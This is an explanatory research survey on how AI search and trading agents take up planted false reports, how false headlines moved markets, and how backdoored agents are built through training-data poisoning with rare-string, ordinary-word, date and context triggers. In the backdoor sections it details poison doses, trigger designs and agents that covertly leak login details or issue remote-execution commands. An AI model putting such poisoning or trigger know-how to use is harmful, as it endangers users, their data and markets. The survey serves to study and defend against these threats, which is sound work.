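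The 0% baseline is unsurprising, since no agent was likely to make up the same nonexistent feature by chance. Five models with web search, including the three that ran the agents, examined each document separately, and all five judged every document misleading. Surprisingly, those three still accepted many of the documents' conclusions when they encountered them in the middle of a long task.

The highest figure comes from *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026). They wrote 540 false claims about invented things, such as a nonexistent Xiaomi wristband. In one of their tests, Qwen3-8B read ten search results and answered once. It accepted the false claim in 88.1% of cases when one result was fabricated, and in at least 98.0% when five or more were.

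With no search results, Qwen3-8B accepted 4.1% of the claims. A better comparison would be with ten genuine pages on a related subject, which might also make a claim sound more familiar. The researchers had also removed any claim that a similar, smaller model accepted without evidence, which kept the baseline low. But neither point seems likely to explain a jump from 4% to 88%.

The 88% figure shouldn't be applied to stronger models. In the main experiment, six copies of a model exchanged messages and shared a small simulated web for ten rounds. Only one copy had instructions to promote the false claim. By the end, the other five accepted it in 85–95% of cases for the Qwen models, but in only 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 40% for Claude Opus 5 and 50% for GPT-5.5.

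Even these lower figures may depend on which model writes the false material. In a smaller test of 100 claims, where Qwen3-8B wrote it, acceptance fell to 18% for Sonnet 5, 10% for Opus 5 and 31% for GPT-5.5. The stronger models may write more convincing articles, or a model may be more likely to accept text in its own style.

### More pages, and their place in the list

The first false page raised the failure rate much more than additional pages did. In the open-source systems that Zhu and colleagues tested, the rate was 54.7% with one false page, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. This supports the earlier finding by Guerra and colleagues that a planted claim doesn't need many copies to work.

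Google's Gemini Deep Research was an exception. Its failure rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three, then levelled off. But the researchers couldn't alter its web search, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local files. An agent has some reason to trust files its user has provided, so the result is weaker evidence of how it treats pages it finds by itself.

Rank within the list also made little difference. Zhu and colleagues put the false documents at the top of the results, at the bottom, or wherever their relevance placed them, and the failure rates were 66.2%, 64.5% and 65.5%, respectively. Dong and colleagues always put their page last and still misled most agents. Ranking still matters for getting into the list, since an agent that reads only ten results won't see a page ranked below them.

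When the false documents appeared mattered far more. If they appeared in the first search, 40.5% of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 85.5% if they appeared just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that finds a false page early has time to find better sources. This is worrying for agents that check the news immediately before they act, although the experiment used research questions, not news.

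### True pages on the same subject

In most of these tests, no genuine page addressed the false claim directly. The background pages that Yu and colleagues used never mentioned the invented wristband, so the nine genuine results could not contradict the one fabricated result. A careful reader might still wonder why no shop or reviewer had heard of the wristband, but an agent that accepts such a claim has not rejected good evidence against it.

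Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested the harder case, where agents could also find the truth. They generated four imaginary worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and wrote 587 questions about them. They removed any question that GPT-5 could often answer from memory. Several articles supported each true answer. They then put one false article at the top of the first search's results and set no limit on how much the agents could search and read.

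| | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People | 98% | 93% |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, failed nearly every question in both conditions. The people used the same search tool and didn't know which condition they were in, so the questions were answerable. But they answered only a small sample of questions from one world, and their figures are much less precise than the models'.

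This looks inconsistent with the results of Dong and colleagues, who found the GPT-5 models among the safest. The difference may be partly because Shah and Ozgur counted every wrong answer, not only those that repeated the false article. It is probably also partly because their worlds contained no familiar publishers. On the real web, a model can use what it has learned about Reuters and the BBC to decide between two sources. In an imaginary world it has to compare the articles themselves, which the people managed to do and the models mostly didn't.

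A direct rebuttal only partly reduced acceptance of the false claims. Yu and colleagues stopped the agent promoting each claim after several rounds, then added one article refuting the claim to the simulated web. Qwen3-8B's final acceptance rate was 57.1%, compared with 84.4% without the rebuttal. Stopping the promoter alone had almost no effect, because its articles remained and the other agents had kept notes on them.

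True pages can also mislead agents. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added accurate pages that answered a slightly different question from the one they asked. In their example, an agent had to name the official winner of the Oscar for Best Picture, but found a page about the film that the presenters had announced first. Across three models and four sets of questions, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points, and by 17.3 in the worst case. An agent waiting for news of a particular event could make the same mistake with a genuine report of a similar one. The calendar agent, for example, might act on a report that the clock had stopped in a neighbouring town.

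### Plausibility and presentation

Yu and colleagues sorted their claims into four levels, from ordinary (a band has a new member) to impossible (a claim that breaks a law of physics or a definition in mathematics). On average, the four Qwen models accepted 97.8% of the most plausible claims and 82.4% of the impossible ones. The subject made a larger difference, with acceptance at 98.1% for claims about commerce, where new products appear all the time, and 72.4% for claims about mathematics.

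Zhu and colleagues varied the apparent source of a document while keeping its conclusion the same. Documents attributed to prestigious institutions succeeded 61.0% of the time, and those attributed to obscure ones 46.2%. Format had a stronger effect. Documents resembling scientific papers succeeded 61.0% of the time, blogs 53.0%, news articles 44.0% and social media posts 37.5%. A fabricated breaking story would normally have to use one of the two least convincing formats. But the tasks were research questions, for which a paper is the natural source, and the order might well differ for questions about today's events.

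None of these experiments measures how agents treat a report of a disaster. In the study by Yu and colleagues, every claim is that some named thing belongs to a category, and in the study by Zhu and colleagues, most claims are findings that a research report might cite. A sudden catastrophe is less plausible than a new wristband, and a lack of coverage by other outlets should count against it, but the experiments don't show whether agents take either into account.

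### Searching again

Dong and colleagues found that an agent can protect itself by looking for a second source. When they raised GPT-4.1 Mini's limit from three searches to six and then nine, its rate of unsafe answers stayed at 74–75% because it usually stopped early. But when they forced it to use all its searches, the rate was 50% with three and 37% with nine.

On their own, agents rarely search more when a search result is false, and they sometimes search less. In the imaginary worlds, GPT-5 used its tools 6.5 times per question without the false article and 6.6 times with it. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tested two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 641 difficult questions that normally take several searches. When the results included a false page that appeared to meet every condition in the question, about 80% of answers matched the one on the page. After reading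 it, the agents made fewer searches and mostly tried to confirm what it said. They often found no support but gave the false answer anyway, and they reported more confidence than agents that had seen no false page.

More searching also has limits. GPT-5 made 162 tool calls on one question in the imaginary worlds and still put the events in the wrong order. The test by Dong and colleagues favoured searching again, because the false page appeared only in the first search. *Breadcrumbing*, a study summarised in the survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), removed this advantage. Follow-up searches often diluted the influence of a single inserted page, but the attack succeeded significantly more often when the researchers added a coordinated false entry to the results of every search.

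A second search can also return copies of the first falsehood. In one run by Yu and colleagues, a GPT-5.5 agent was at first uncertain about the Xiaomi wristband because only one search result mentioned it and the other two were about different products. By the next round, other agents had accepted the claim and published articles about it. The agent searched again, found three articles about the wristband, all based on the same invented claim, and accepted that it existed. It then wrote another article. The rabies hoax had spread in much the same way.

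### From inserted pages to the live web

Salesforce researchers measured how much inserting false pages directly exaggerates the danger. They added 641 false pages, one for each question, to a collection of more than 100,000 ordinary documents and had the agents search it by keyword. The larger model gave the planted answer to 22.9% of questions, compared with about 80% when the page was inserted directly. If the model accepted false pages equally often in both tests, the false page reached it for roughly 29% of questions (22.9 ÷ 80). Less specific pages, each supporting one fact from the question, succeeded 18.5% of the time.

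The model answered only 21.9% of these questions correctly even with no false pages in the collection, and 9.0% with them. It often had no good answer to compare with the false one. Salesforce had also taken the planted answers from other models' mistakes, so the agents might have reached a few of them without the false pages.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes an experiment closer to a real search. The researchers, at Cornell Tech, noticed that deep research agents kept returning to the same Reddit threads and other user-edited pages regardless of how the user phrased the question. Someone could therefore add a sentence to one of these pages instead of getting a new page ranked. The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source systems, all using GPT-4o Mini and real Google results. Whenever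 Google returned the chosen page, their software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to the copy the agent read, without changing the live page.

The altered text reached the agents in 57–76% of runs, depending on the system. Once it had, 38–51% of reports named the invented item, and no report named it otherwise. For one system, Co-STORM, the calculation is

60.6% reached × 50.6% named once reached ≈ 30.7% of all reports

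The overall rate across all three systems was 22–37%. The paper's abstract gives only the higher figures, but Triedman told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that success rates were between 20% and 40%. Results also varied by topic. Co-STORM recommended an invented roadside assistance service in 67% of the runs that the text reached, but an invented cryptocurrency in 30%.

The table compares the experiments that allow both chances to be measured or estimated.

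| Experiment | How the false text reached the agent | Reached | False answer once reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Inserted into the first search | Whenever the agent searched | 5–91% |
| Zhu and colleagues, open-source systems | Matched the agent's own searches | 72–98% | 51–81% |
| Cornell Tech, 11 topics | Added to a page that Google returned | 57–76% | 38–51% |
| Cornell Tech, medical supplements | Added to search results, with more varied questions | 21.5% | 46.5% |
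| Salesforce, larger model | Found by keyword among 100,000 documents | About 29% (estimated) | About 80% |

Agents encounter false text much less often when it has to turn up in a search, while whether they accept it depends more on the model and the claim. Final answers alone may not show whether an agent rejected the false text or never found it. With the model Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker adopted the false conclusion in 55% of tasks and DeerFlow in 76%. Most of this gap arose because WebThinker's searches missed the false documents more often, and very little because it rejected them more often after finding them. For an agent with a backdoor, encountering a false report might matter more than accepting it, since a hidden rule could respond to a report that the agent's written answer rejects.

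Even the lower figures for reach probably overstate how far planted text would spread in practice. The keyword search in the Salesforce test ignores links, reputation and spam, and the collection was tiny compared with the web. The Cornell Tech researchers chose each page after seeing which ones the agents retrieved for the same set of questions. An outsider would have to guess those pages from ordinary searches, and the results might change before the text took effect. The researchers also didn't test whether moderators would remove the text first. Wikipedia's editors reversed the false report of Altman's death within an hour, but one editor's hundreds of invented articles about Russian history survived on the Chinese Wikipedia for over a decade.

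Commercial systems also differ in how often they cite user-edited pages, which made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports but only three of 748 in those from OpenAI's Deep Research. A false comment on Reddit might therefore influence Gemini's system and rarely reach OpenAI's, although citations don't show everything a system has read. Agents built on different search systems would not all see the same page, which matters for anyone hoping to reach many agents at once.

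Some evidence suggests that unreliable pages reach agents even when researchers don't plant them. Dong and colleagues collected 8,933 highly ranked results for ordinary questions and classed 380 (4.3%) as content farms or similarly unreliable sites. In a separate test of 1,000 health questions, switching on web search changed an agent's yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. After the Cornell Tech team released a draft of their paper, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said people were already trying to manipulate AI answers there.

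None of the experiments measured how quickly a new page can reach an agent, which is crucial for a false report of a sudden event. *Lazy Grounding* acknowledges that a simulated search provides no evidence about indexing, ranking, freshness or source reputation. Dong and colleagues came closest to simulating breaking news. They wrote each false page as if it had appeared on the day of the test, about something too recent for the models to have learned in training, but they guaranteed the page a place in the search results.

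## Trading systems that acted on false headlines

Stock markets provide the best record so far of automated systems acting on fresh false news. Some trading programs have read news feeds for decades and can act in a fraction of a second. Exchanges log the time and price of every trade, so anyone can follow the effect of a false report minute by minute, which the experiments on search agents did not allow. But prices reflect the combined effect of all trades, so they don't show which traders were programs, or whether a program had read the report or only reacted to falling prices.

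### United Airlines, September 2008

The parent company of United Airlines filed for bankruptcy in December 2002, and the Chicago Tribune reported it. Early on Sunday 7 September 2008, a link to the Tribune article appeared among the popular stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper. According to *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008), Google's crawler found the link within 19 minutes. The article had no date, but the page showed that day's date at the top, so Google News indexed the story as new. The first reader arrived from Google News three minutes later.

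The story then did no harm for about 33 hours, as Columbia Journalism Review pointed out. On Monday morning, an employee of a financial information firm who was searching the web for recent bankruptcies sent a summary of the story to traders' Bloomberg terminals. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs the rest of the day.

| Time (New York) | What happened | Share price |
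|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The summary reaches Bloomberg terminals | $11.85 |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its lowest point, after a sharp fall that began at 10:57 | $3.00 |
| 11:07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | Trading halted |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | The day ends 11.2% below Friday's close | $10.92 |

Software found the article, gave it the wrong date and made it searchable. A person then mistook it for current news and passed it on. It isn't clear how many of the sellers were programs.

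The price had recovered more than half of its loss before Nasdaq halted trading, so the halt didn't stop the fall, but it gave United time to deny the story before trading resumed. Some traders had presumably already noticed that the story was old, or thought $3 was too cheap. One clue to the story's age was that it gave United's share price as 97 cents.

The shares did not fully recover until the seventh day, when they reached the price that Carvalho and colleagues estimated they would have had without the false story. The estimate used the movements of the whole market, other airlines and the oil price. Shares in four other large US airlines also fell, by between 26% and 32% at their lowest points. Nasdaq refused to cancel any trades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*, so anyone who had sold at $3 kept the loss.

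### The Associated Press account, April 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* puts the post at 1:08 pm. The Dow Jones index of large US companies fell about 1% in two minutes, from 14,697 to 14,554, and had fully recovered by 1:18 pm. The S&P 500, a broader index, briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, according to a Reuters estimate that International Business Times reported. The episode ended when AP and the White House denied the story within minutes.

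Programs probably did more of the trading here than in the United case, but experts disagreed about what had triggered them. Joe Saluzzi, a trader and critic of high-speed trading, thought that programs might have sold on the tweet itself. Rich Brown, who ran a Thomson Reuters service that sold machine-readable news, said that even the slowest computer couldn't have missed that combination of words. His service excluded Twitter because it contained too much noise.

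Others thought that people had read the tweet and briefly stopped buying, and that programs had sold in response to the lack of buyers. If so, most of the programs never read the false report. A few human readers would have been enough to trigger the selling, because their hesitation affected everyone else through prices.

### The tariff pause, April 2025

The third false report began as a misreading of a real interview. US shares had been falling since President Donald Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April 2025. At about 8:30 am on 7 April, Fox News asked Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, whether the president would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that the president would decide.

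CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) traced how the false report spread. At 10:11 an obscure X account called Hammer Capital posted that Trump was considering a tariff pause for all countries except China. A much larger account, Walter Bloomberg, repeated this at 10:13. The business channel CNBC read it out by 10:15, and Reuters sent an alert citing CNBC at 10:19. The S&P 500 rose by nearly 6% in ten minutes, according to The Journal, an Irish news site, and gained about $2.4 trillion in value.

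Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*, found that prices began climbing at 10:09, two minutes before the post on X, so the post didn't start the rise. Hammer Capital said that trading desks were already passing the headline around by then, and nobody has established where they got it. The rumour had probably caused the rise, but the people behind Walter Bloomberg judged the headline credible partly because the market was moving. CNBC's presenters were also looking for an explanation of the rally when they read the headline out.

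In the visible cases, it was mostly people who passed the false headline on. NDTV's *This Is Madness* (2025) describes a head trader in Manhattan screaming the news across the trading floor. Programs must have traded on it too, but no account gives their share of the trading.

At 10:33 CNBC reported that the White House had called the story "fake news", and by 10:40 the market had lost over $2.2 trillion of the gain. NDTV reported that the whole rise and fall took only 15 minutes. If so, much of the fall came before the denial, which is plausible because CNBC's reporters had been telling viewers that the White House hadn't confirmed the headline.

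Two days later Trump announced a real 90-day pause for all countries except China. A system waiting for this event would have acted two days early because of the false report.

### Language models that read the headlines

Many trading programs in 2013 just counted positive and negative words in headlines. Newer ones can give the headlines to a language model. Researchers usually back-test such systems, which means replaying a strategy on past prices.

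In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) built a trading system that combined a price forecast with a language model's reading of the day's headlines. Trading ten large US stocks with $1 million over 14 months, it earned 19.2% without interference, while a version that ignored the news earned 7.9%. The researchers then altered real headlines about one stock on one day so that the model misread them, and repeated this for every stock and day, for a total of about 8,000 runs.

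Two kinds of alteration to the headlines reduced the final return by an average of 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points. The worst case, altering the Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024, reduced it by 17.7 points, but altering the Nvidia headlines on the following day raised it by 4.6 points. One wrong trade changes how much money is available for all later ones, so part of each result is luck, and the average loss is better evidence than the worst case. On average the system still made a healthy profit, so its owner might never have noticed the alterations. The system made at most one decision per stock per day and traded the next morning, so the experiment can't show how fast a false report takes effect.

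In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) used entirely invented news. They gave two kinds of agent $5,000 each and replayed one October's prices for about 100 stocks. The adaptive agent chose its own tools and steps, while the rule-bound agent always followed the same stages.

| Agent and news | Return | Largest fall from a peak | Average share of the portfolio in one stock |
|---|---|---|---|
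| Adaptive, no added news | 7.81% | 2.33% | 26% |
| Adaptive, real news | 11.59% | 4.67% | 43% |
| Adaptive, invented news | 5.26% | 4.92% | 41% |
| Rule-bound, invented news | 5.83% | 0.99% | 13% |

The adaptive agent put large sums into whatever the news favoured, which worked well with real news but cost it more than half of its return when the news was invented. Yan and colleagues concluded that the rule-bound agent resisted invented news better, with a return close to its normal level. But elsewhere in the paper its normal return is about 1%, so it apparently did much better with false news than without it. One month of trading is too short for such returns to mean much. The last column is more convincing, because an agent that never puts much into one stock can't lose much on one false story.

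The fixed stages didn't protect the rule-bound agent from every kind of false information. When the researchers corrupted its record of what it owned, it kept selling shares it didn't have and lost 61% of its money. In another test, on a tool-using agent, a compromised data tool worked normally until a chosen date and then supplied false prices that showed a crash. The agent bought Microsoft and Apple shares, sold them the next day, and a day later still counted the Apple shares among its holdings. The trigger was in the tool, so testing the model alone would not have revealed it.

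*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) compared false news with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text meant to override an agent's instructions. The experiment used a simple trading agent running on GPT-4o Mini and covered 15 US stocks and about 10,000 decisions. Prompt injection changed 14% of decisions and fabricated news changed 62%. A trading agent is supposed to act on news such as a chief executive's arrest, whereas an order to ignore its instructions conflicts with its task.

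Two short false reports changed the decision for all 15 stocks. The same claim could change every decision in one wording and none in another. Among stronger models, false factual reports still changed 93% of GPT-4o's decisions, and GPT-5 did no better. Wang and Saxena counted any change in the action or the number of shares, so the 62% may include small adjustments to an order. Each agent traded alone on past prices, so the experiment didn't measure any effect on the market.

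Dividing the work among several agents helps only in some designs. *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems*, a study from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, split a trading system into an analyst, a researcher, a trader and a risk manager. In tests on six large technology stocks, it found weaknesses in every role, and manipulated text that reached one agent could affect the decisions of those after it. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) found that planted social media posts sharply reduced returns relative to risk, but that the drop was smaller with some arrangements of agents. In tests by Wang and Saxena, false news succeeded 74% of the time when agents debated as equals and 9% of the time in a hierarchical design. In the hierarchical design, the false story still appeared in the other agents' messages, but the agent that made the final trade stopped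 it.

### Many agents on one feed

If agents make unrelated mistakes, the mistakes tend to cancel out in a large market. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, examined what happens when the mistakes are related. They looked at the part of each agent's trading that the gap between a stock's price and its true value didn't explain. For N agents, the variance of the average of these deviations is

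(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance for a single agent and ρ is the average correlation between agents. The first term shrinks towards zero as the number of agents grows, but the second stays the same. Across seven language models, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of agents would remove only about half of the variance. The deviations of more capable models were more strongly correlated. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so using several suppliers may not help much.

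Correlation between traders can also be useful. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, adding more language-model traders brought prices closer to the true value when the shared information was accurate. The researchers then gave every trader eight comments saying that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured whether the agents followed instructions.

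Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated the effect of a single false headline. They first recorded how three recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, would trade after reading it. All three sold their whole position, though Luna did so in only 77% of its answers. DeepSeek and Gemini also sold on the 2013 AP tweet, while Luna held.

The researchers then put hundreds of agents with these habits into a simulated market for one stock. They defined a crash as a fall to at least 5% below the stock's true value. When the agents had DeepSeek's habits, the headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300 or more. In one run with 400 agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes, fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes as other traders bought.

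The agents all decided once every four minutes, so their orders arrived close together. When each agent had its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%. Mixing the three models made almost no difference. When the headline reached only half of the agents, 200 agents never caused a crash and 400 always did. A large enough group can therefore cause a crash even if its members don't act at exactly the same moment or some of them miss the headline.

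The simulated stock was thinly traded, and crashing a busier one would take proportionally more agents. Wang and Saxena calculate that 1,500 agents could crash a market five times as deep. That is about 1% of the AI-agent accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock and make the same decision. Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden told lawmakers that the bank's tests for this risk would focus on "herding" that could amplify sell-offs, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

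### The comparison with backdoored agents

The market cases resemble a backdoor with an event trigger in that nobody had to contact each trader. One report was enough, and traders reacted within minutes because many were already watching the feed it appeared on. The United story is the best evidence that the feed matters, since it was on Google News for 33 hours with no visible effect on the share price, which collapsed within minutes once the story reached Bloomberg terminals. Agents that follow the same news feed could react almost together, whereas agents that search the web only when a user asks something would come across a planted report at scattered times, even if it were easy to find.

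The corrections also came quickly. United's denial appeared 23 minutes after the story reached the terminals, and the White House denied the tariff story 22 minutes after the first post on X. AP issued its correction within a few minutes. An agent that checked the news once an hour would probably have found the denial alongside the report, or instead of it. But false financial news may be corrected unusually quickly because traders can make money by spotting it first. A planted report that didn't affect anyone's investments might go uncorrected for much longer.

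Trading systems are a weaker guide to whether a backdoor would activate at all. They are designed to respond to news, and almost any report that seems to affect a company's value will trigger them, whereas a backdoored agent has to recognise one particular event. Traders also react to one another through prices, so a few who read a report can move a whole market. If a hidden rule responds only to reports of an event, each agent would have to read a report for itself.

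The largest difference is that a share price recovers because buyers profit from correcting the mistake, whereas nobody profits in the same way from restoring files that an agent has deleted. There may also be no copy to restore. The traders who sold United at $3 were in a similar position, because their sales stood even after the price recovered. If backdoored agents deleted data as soon as they read a false report, a denial 20 minutes later would help only the owners of agents that hadn't yet read the report.

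## Experiments with backdoored agents and their triggers

Researchers have built backdoored agents in the laboratory to learn how much tampering a backdoor requires and what triggers it. Someone can tamper with a model during pretraining or fine-tuning. In pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns from an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, so anyone who publishes online could in principle contribute. In fine-tuning, which is shorter, a developer trains the model further on chosen examples. Outsiders don't normally have access to those examples, but anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose weights are public), fine-tune it and upload the altered version.

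### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested poisoning during pretraining. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the ordinary text.

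The poisoned documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a particular string. With 250 documents this worked at every model size, and with 100 it didn't work at all. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the effect. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the text, which would have made large models very hard to poison.

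Gibberish is easy to measure in a model that can't yet follow instructions, but it is a very simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they left agents to future work. In a smaller experiment with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The 250-document result is therefore weak evidence about agents, as it is about the Pravda pages in Common Crawl.

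The researchers also put their documents straight into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted as a comment on a random web page would get that far. They multiplied the share of pages with comments, the share of comments that survive when software extracts a page's text, and the share that then pass the quality filters:

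3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. That is a lot of work, but feasible with automated tools. Graf and colleagues simulated the process with one public set of filters, and the filters at large AI companies may be stricter or looser.

### From poisoned text to a working agent

A year after the 250-document study, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, traced a backdoor from pretraining to a finished agent. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 0.1% came from poisoned documents. They then trained each model in three further stages on clean data, turning it into an agent that writes commands for a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that would let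 an outsider run programs on the user's machine.

The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One was a string of unusual characters that ordinary text doesn't contain. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily appear in a request from someone who works at Anthropic.

To measure success, they gave each agent about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger, 32 times each. A prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the harmful command at least once in the 32 attempts. Their reason was that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times, and an attacker needs only one success. They also reported how often a single attempt worked. The results for the largest model were:

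| Trigger | Success within 32 attempts | Success in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-attempt measure suits an attacker who wants to break into one company and doesn't need to do it at a particular time. It overstates how well a backdoor would work if it were meant to make many agents act together, because each agent may encounter the trigger only once. If 1,000 of these agents each encountered it once, about 509 would act if the trigger were the ordinary string, and about 18 if it were the rare one.

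Repeating a prompt also helped less than one might expect. If every prompt with the rare string had had the same 1.8% chance of success each time, the share that succeeded within 32 attempts would have been

1 − 0.982³² ≈ 44%

Only 10.5% of the prompts ever worked, which suggests that the text around a trigger matters a great deal.

The poisoned models almost never issued the command without the trigger. The rate was zero on a standard set of command-line tasks and at most 0.06% on the test prompts with the trigger removed. The second figure may be slightly too low, because Hu and colleagues had excluded tasks that might act as triggers by themselves, such as requests to install software. The poisoned models also scored about as well as clean ones on tests of ability, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

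Clean training did not remove the backdoor. With the ordinary string, the largest model's 32-attempt success rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first clean stage, then barely changed. The model seems to have learned the hidden rule during pretraining but been unable to follow it properly until it learned to act as an agent.

These results needed far more poisoned text than the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues equate 2,500 documents with 0.0005% of their training data, so 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. When they used only 2,500, which together were about as long as Souly and colleagues' 250, the rare string worked on just 1.4% of prompts within 32 attempts. They ran this test once and didn't try the ordinary string at that dose, though it might have worked better.

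With the ordinary string, the success rate rose steadily with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. Hu and colleagues expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. They may be right, but this extrapolates a long way from three small models. Chance also had a large effect on the results. Three training runs of the middle model that differed only in their random starting points gave 24.4%, 83.5% and a figure in between. A second kind of poisoned document was much less effective, succeeding 3.2% of the time with the ordinary string and never with the rare one.

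Other planted effects fade during clean training. Graf and colleagues poisoned models of up to 1.3 billion parameters to prefer one company to its rival, with no trigger. With 0.1% poisoned data, the largest model's preference rose by 19.0 percentage points after pretraining, but only 2.6 points of that increase remained after fine-tuning. In the smallest model, the effect fell from 18.6 points to 7.4, so it faded more in larger models. The lack of a trigger may explain some of the difference from Hu and colleagues' results. Fine-tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, but if the trigger never appears in the fine-tuning data, nothing corrects the model's response to it.

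Training that targets backdoors works much better. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) assumed a defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The defender installs a second, known backdoor and then trains the model to ignore it. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed nearly all the rest. Sometimes the first step made the old trigger produce the second backdoor's behaviour. Developers who fine-tune the same poisoned model for different purposes might therefore end up with agents that no longer react the same way.

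### What activates each kind of trigger

A rare string needs a messenger, who therefore controls the timing. Accidents are very unlikely because nobody types such a string by chance.

The attacker doesn't have to deliver the ordinary string, because the victim's own request contains it. The trigger worked just as well with file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned the general pattern. But the attacker can't choose the date, because the backdoor activates whenever someone mentions a matching path, from the day the agent is deployed.

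*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists combinations of ordinary terms and indications of time among the possible triggers, and researchers have tried both in agents. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 to 20 billion parameters to leak stored personal information when a question contained certain words, in any order. One trigger combined the names of two livestreaming tools. Anyone who asks about the subject can activate such a backdoor unknowingly, so the builder can choose the kind of victim but can't set the date. Zhang and Pei also describe how a retrieved page could supply the words and reactivate the agent later in a conversation, although their figures for long conversations are estimates that assume this reactivation works.

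More words made the trigger more precise. On general questions unrelated to the trigger, the false activation rate was 0.8–1.2% with one word, 0.2–0.3% with two and about 0.1% with four or five. Most of these questions were not about livestreaming or the other target subjects. People who work in those fields presumably use some of the trigger words far more often, so many of them would probably set off a one-word trigger by accident.

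A backdoor triggered by the date can activate without anyone sending a trigger, whoever the user is. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to send the user's login details to an outsider when the date in the agent's instructions fell in 2026. The agent still did the job the user had asked for, and its reply never mentioned the extra action. Every copy with a correct date would become active on 1 January 2026. A false news report could not activate the agents earlier, because they took the year from their instructions, but whoever set the date there could do so, perhaps by accident.

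| Trigger | Acted with the trigger | Acted without it | What activates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string (Hu and colleagues) | 1.8% | At most 0.06% | Someone who gets the string to the agent |
| Ordinary string (Hu and colleagues) | 50.9% | At most 0.06% | A request that happens to contain it |
| One to five words (Zhang and Pei) | 94–99% | 0.1–1.2% | A question on the chosen subject |
| Calendar year (Pallakonda and colleagues) | At least 99.6% | 0–0.6% | The date in the agent's instructions |
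| Place, network address, language or formal style (Huang and colleagues) | About 100% | 0% | A user or setting that fits |

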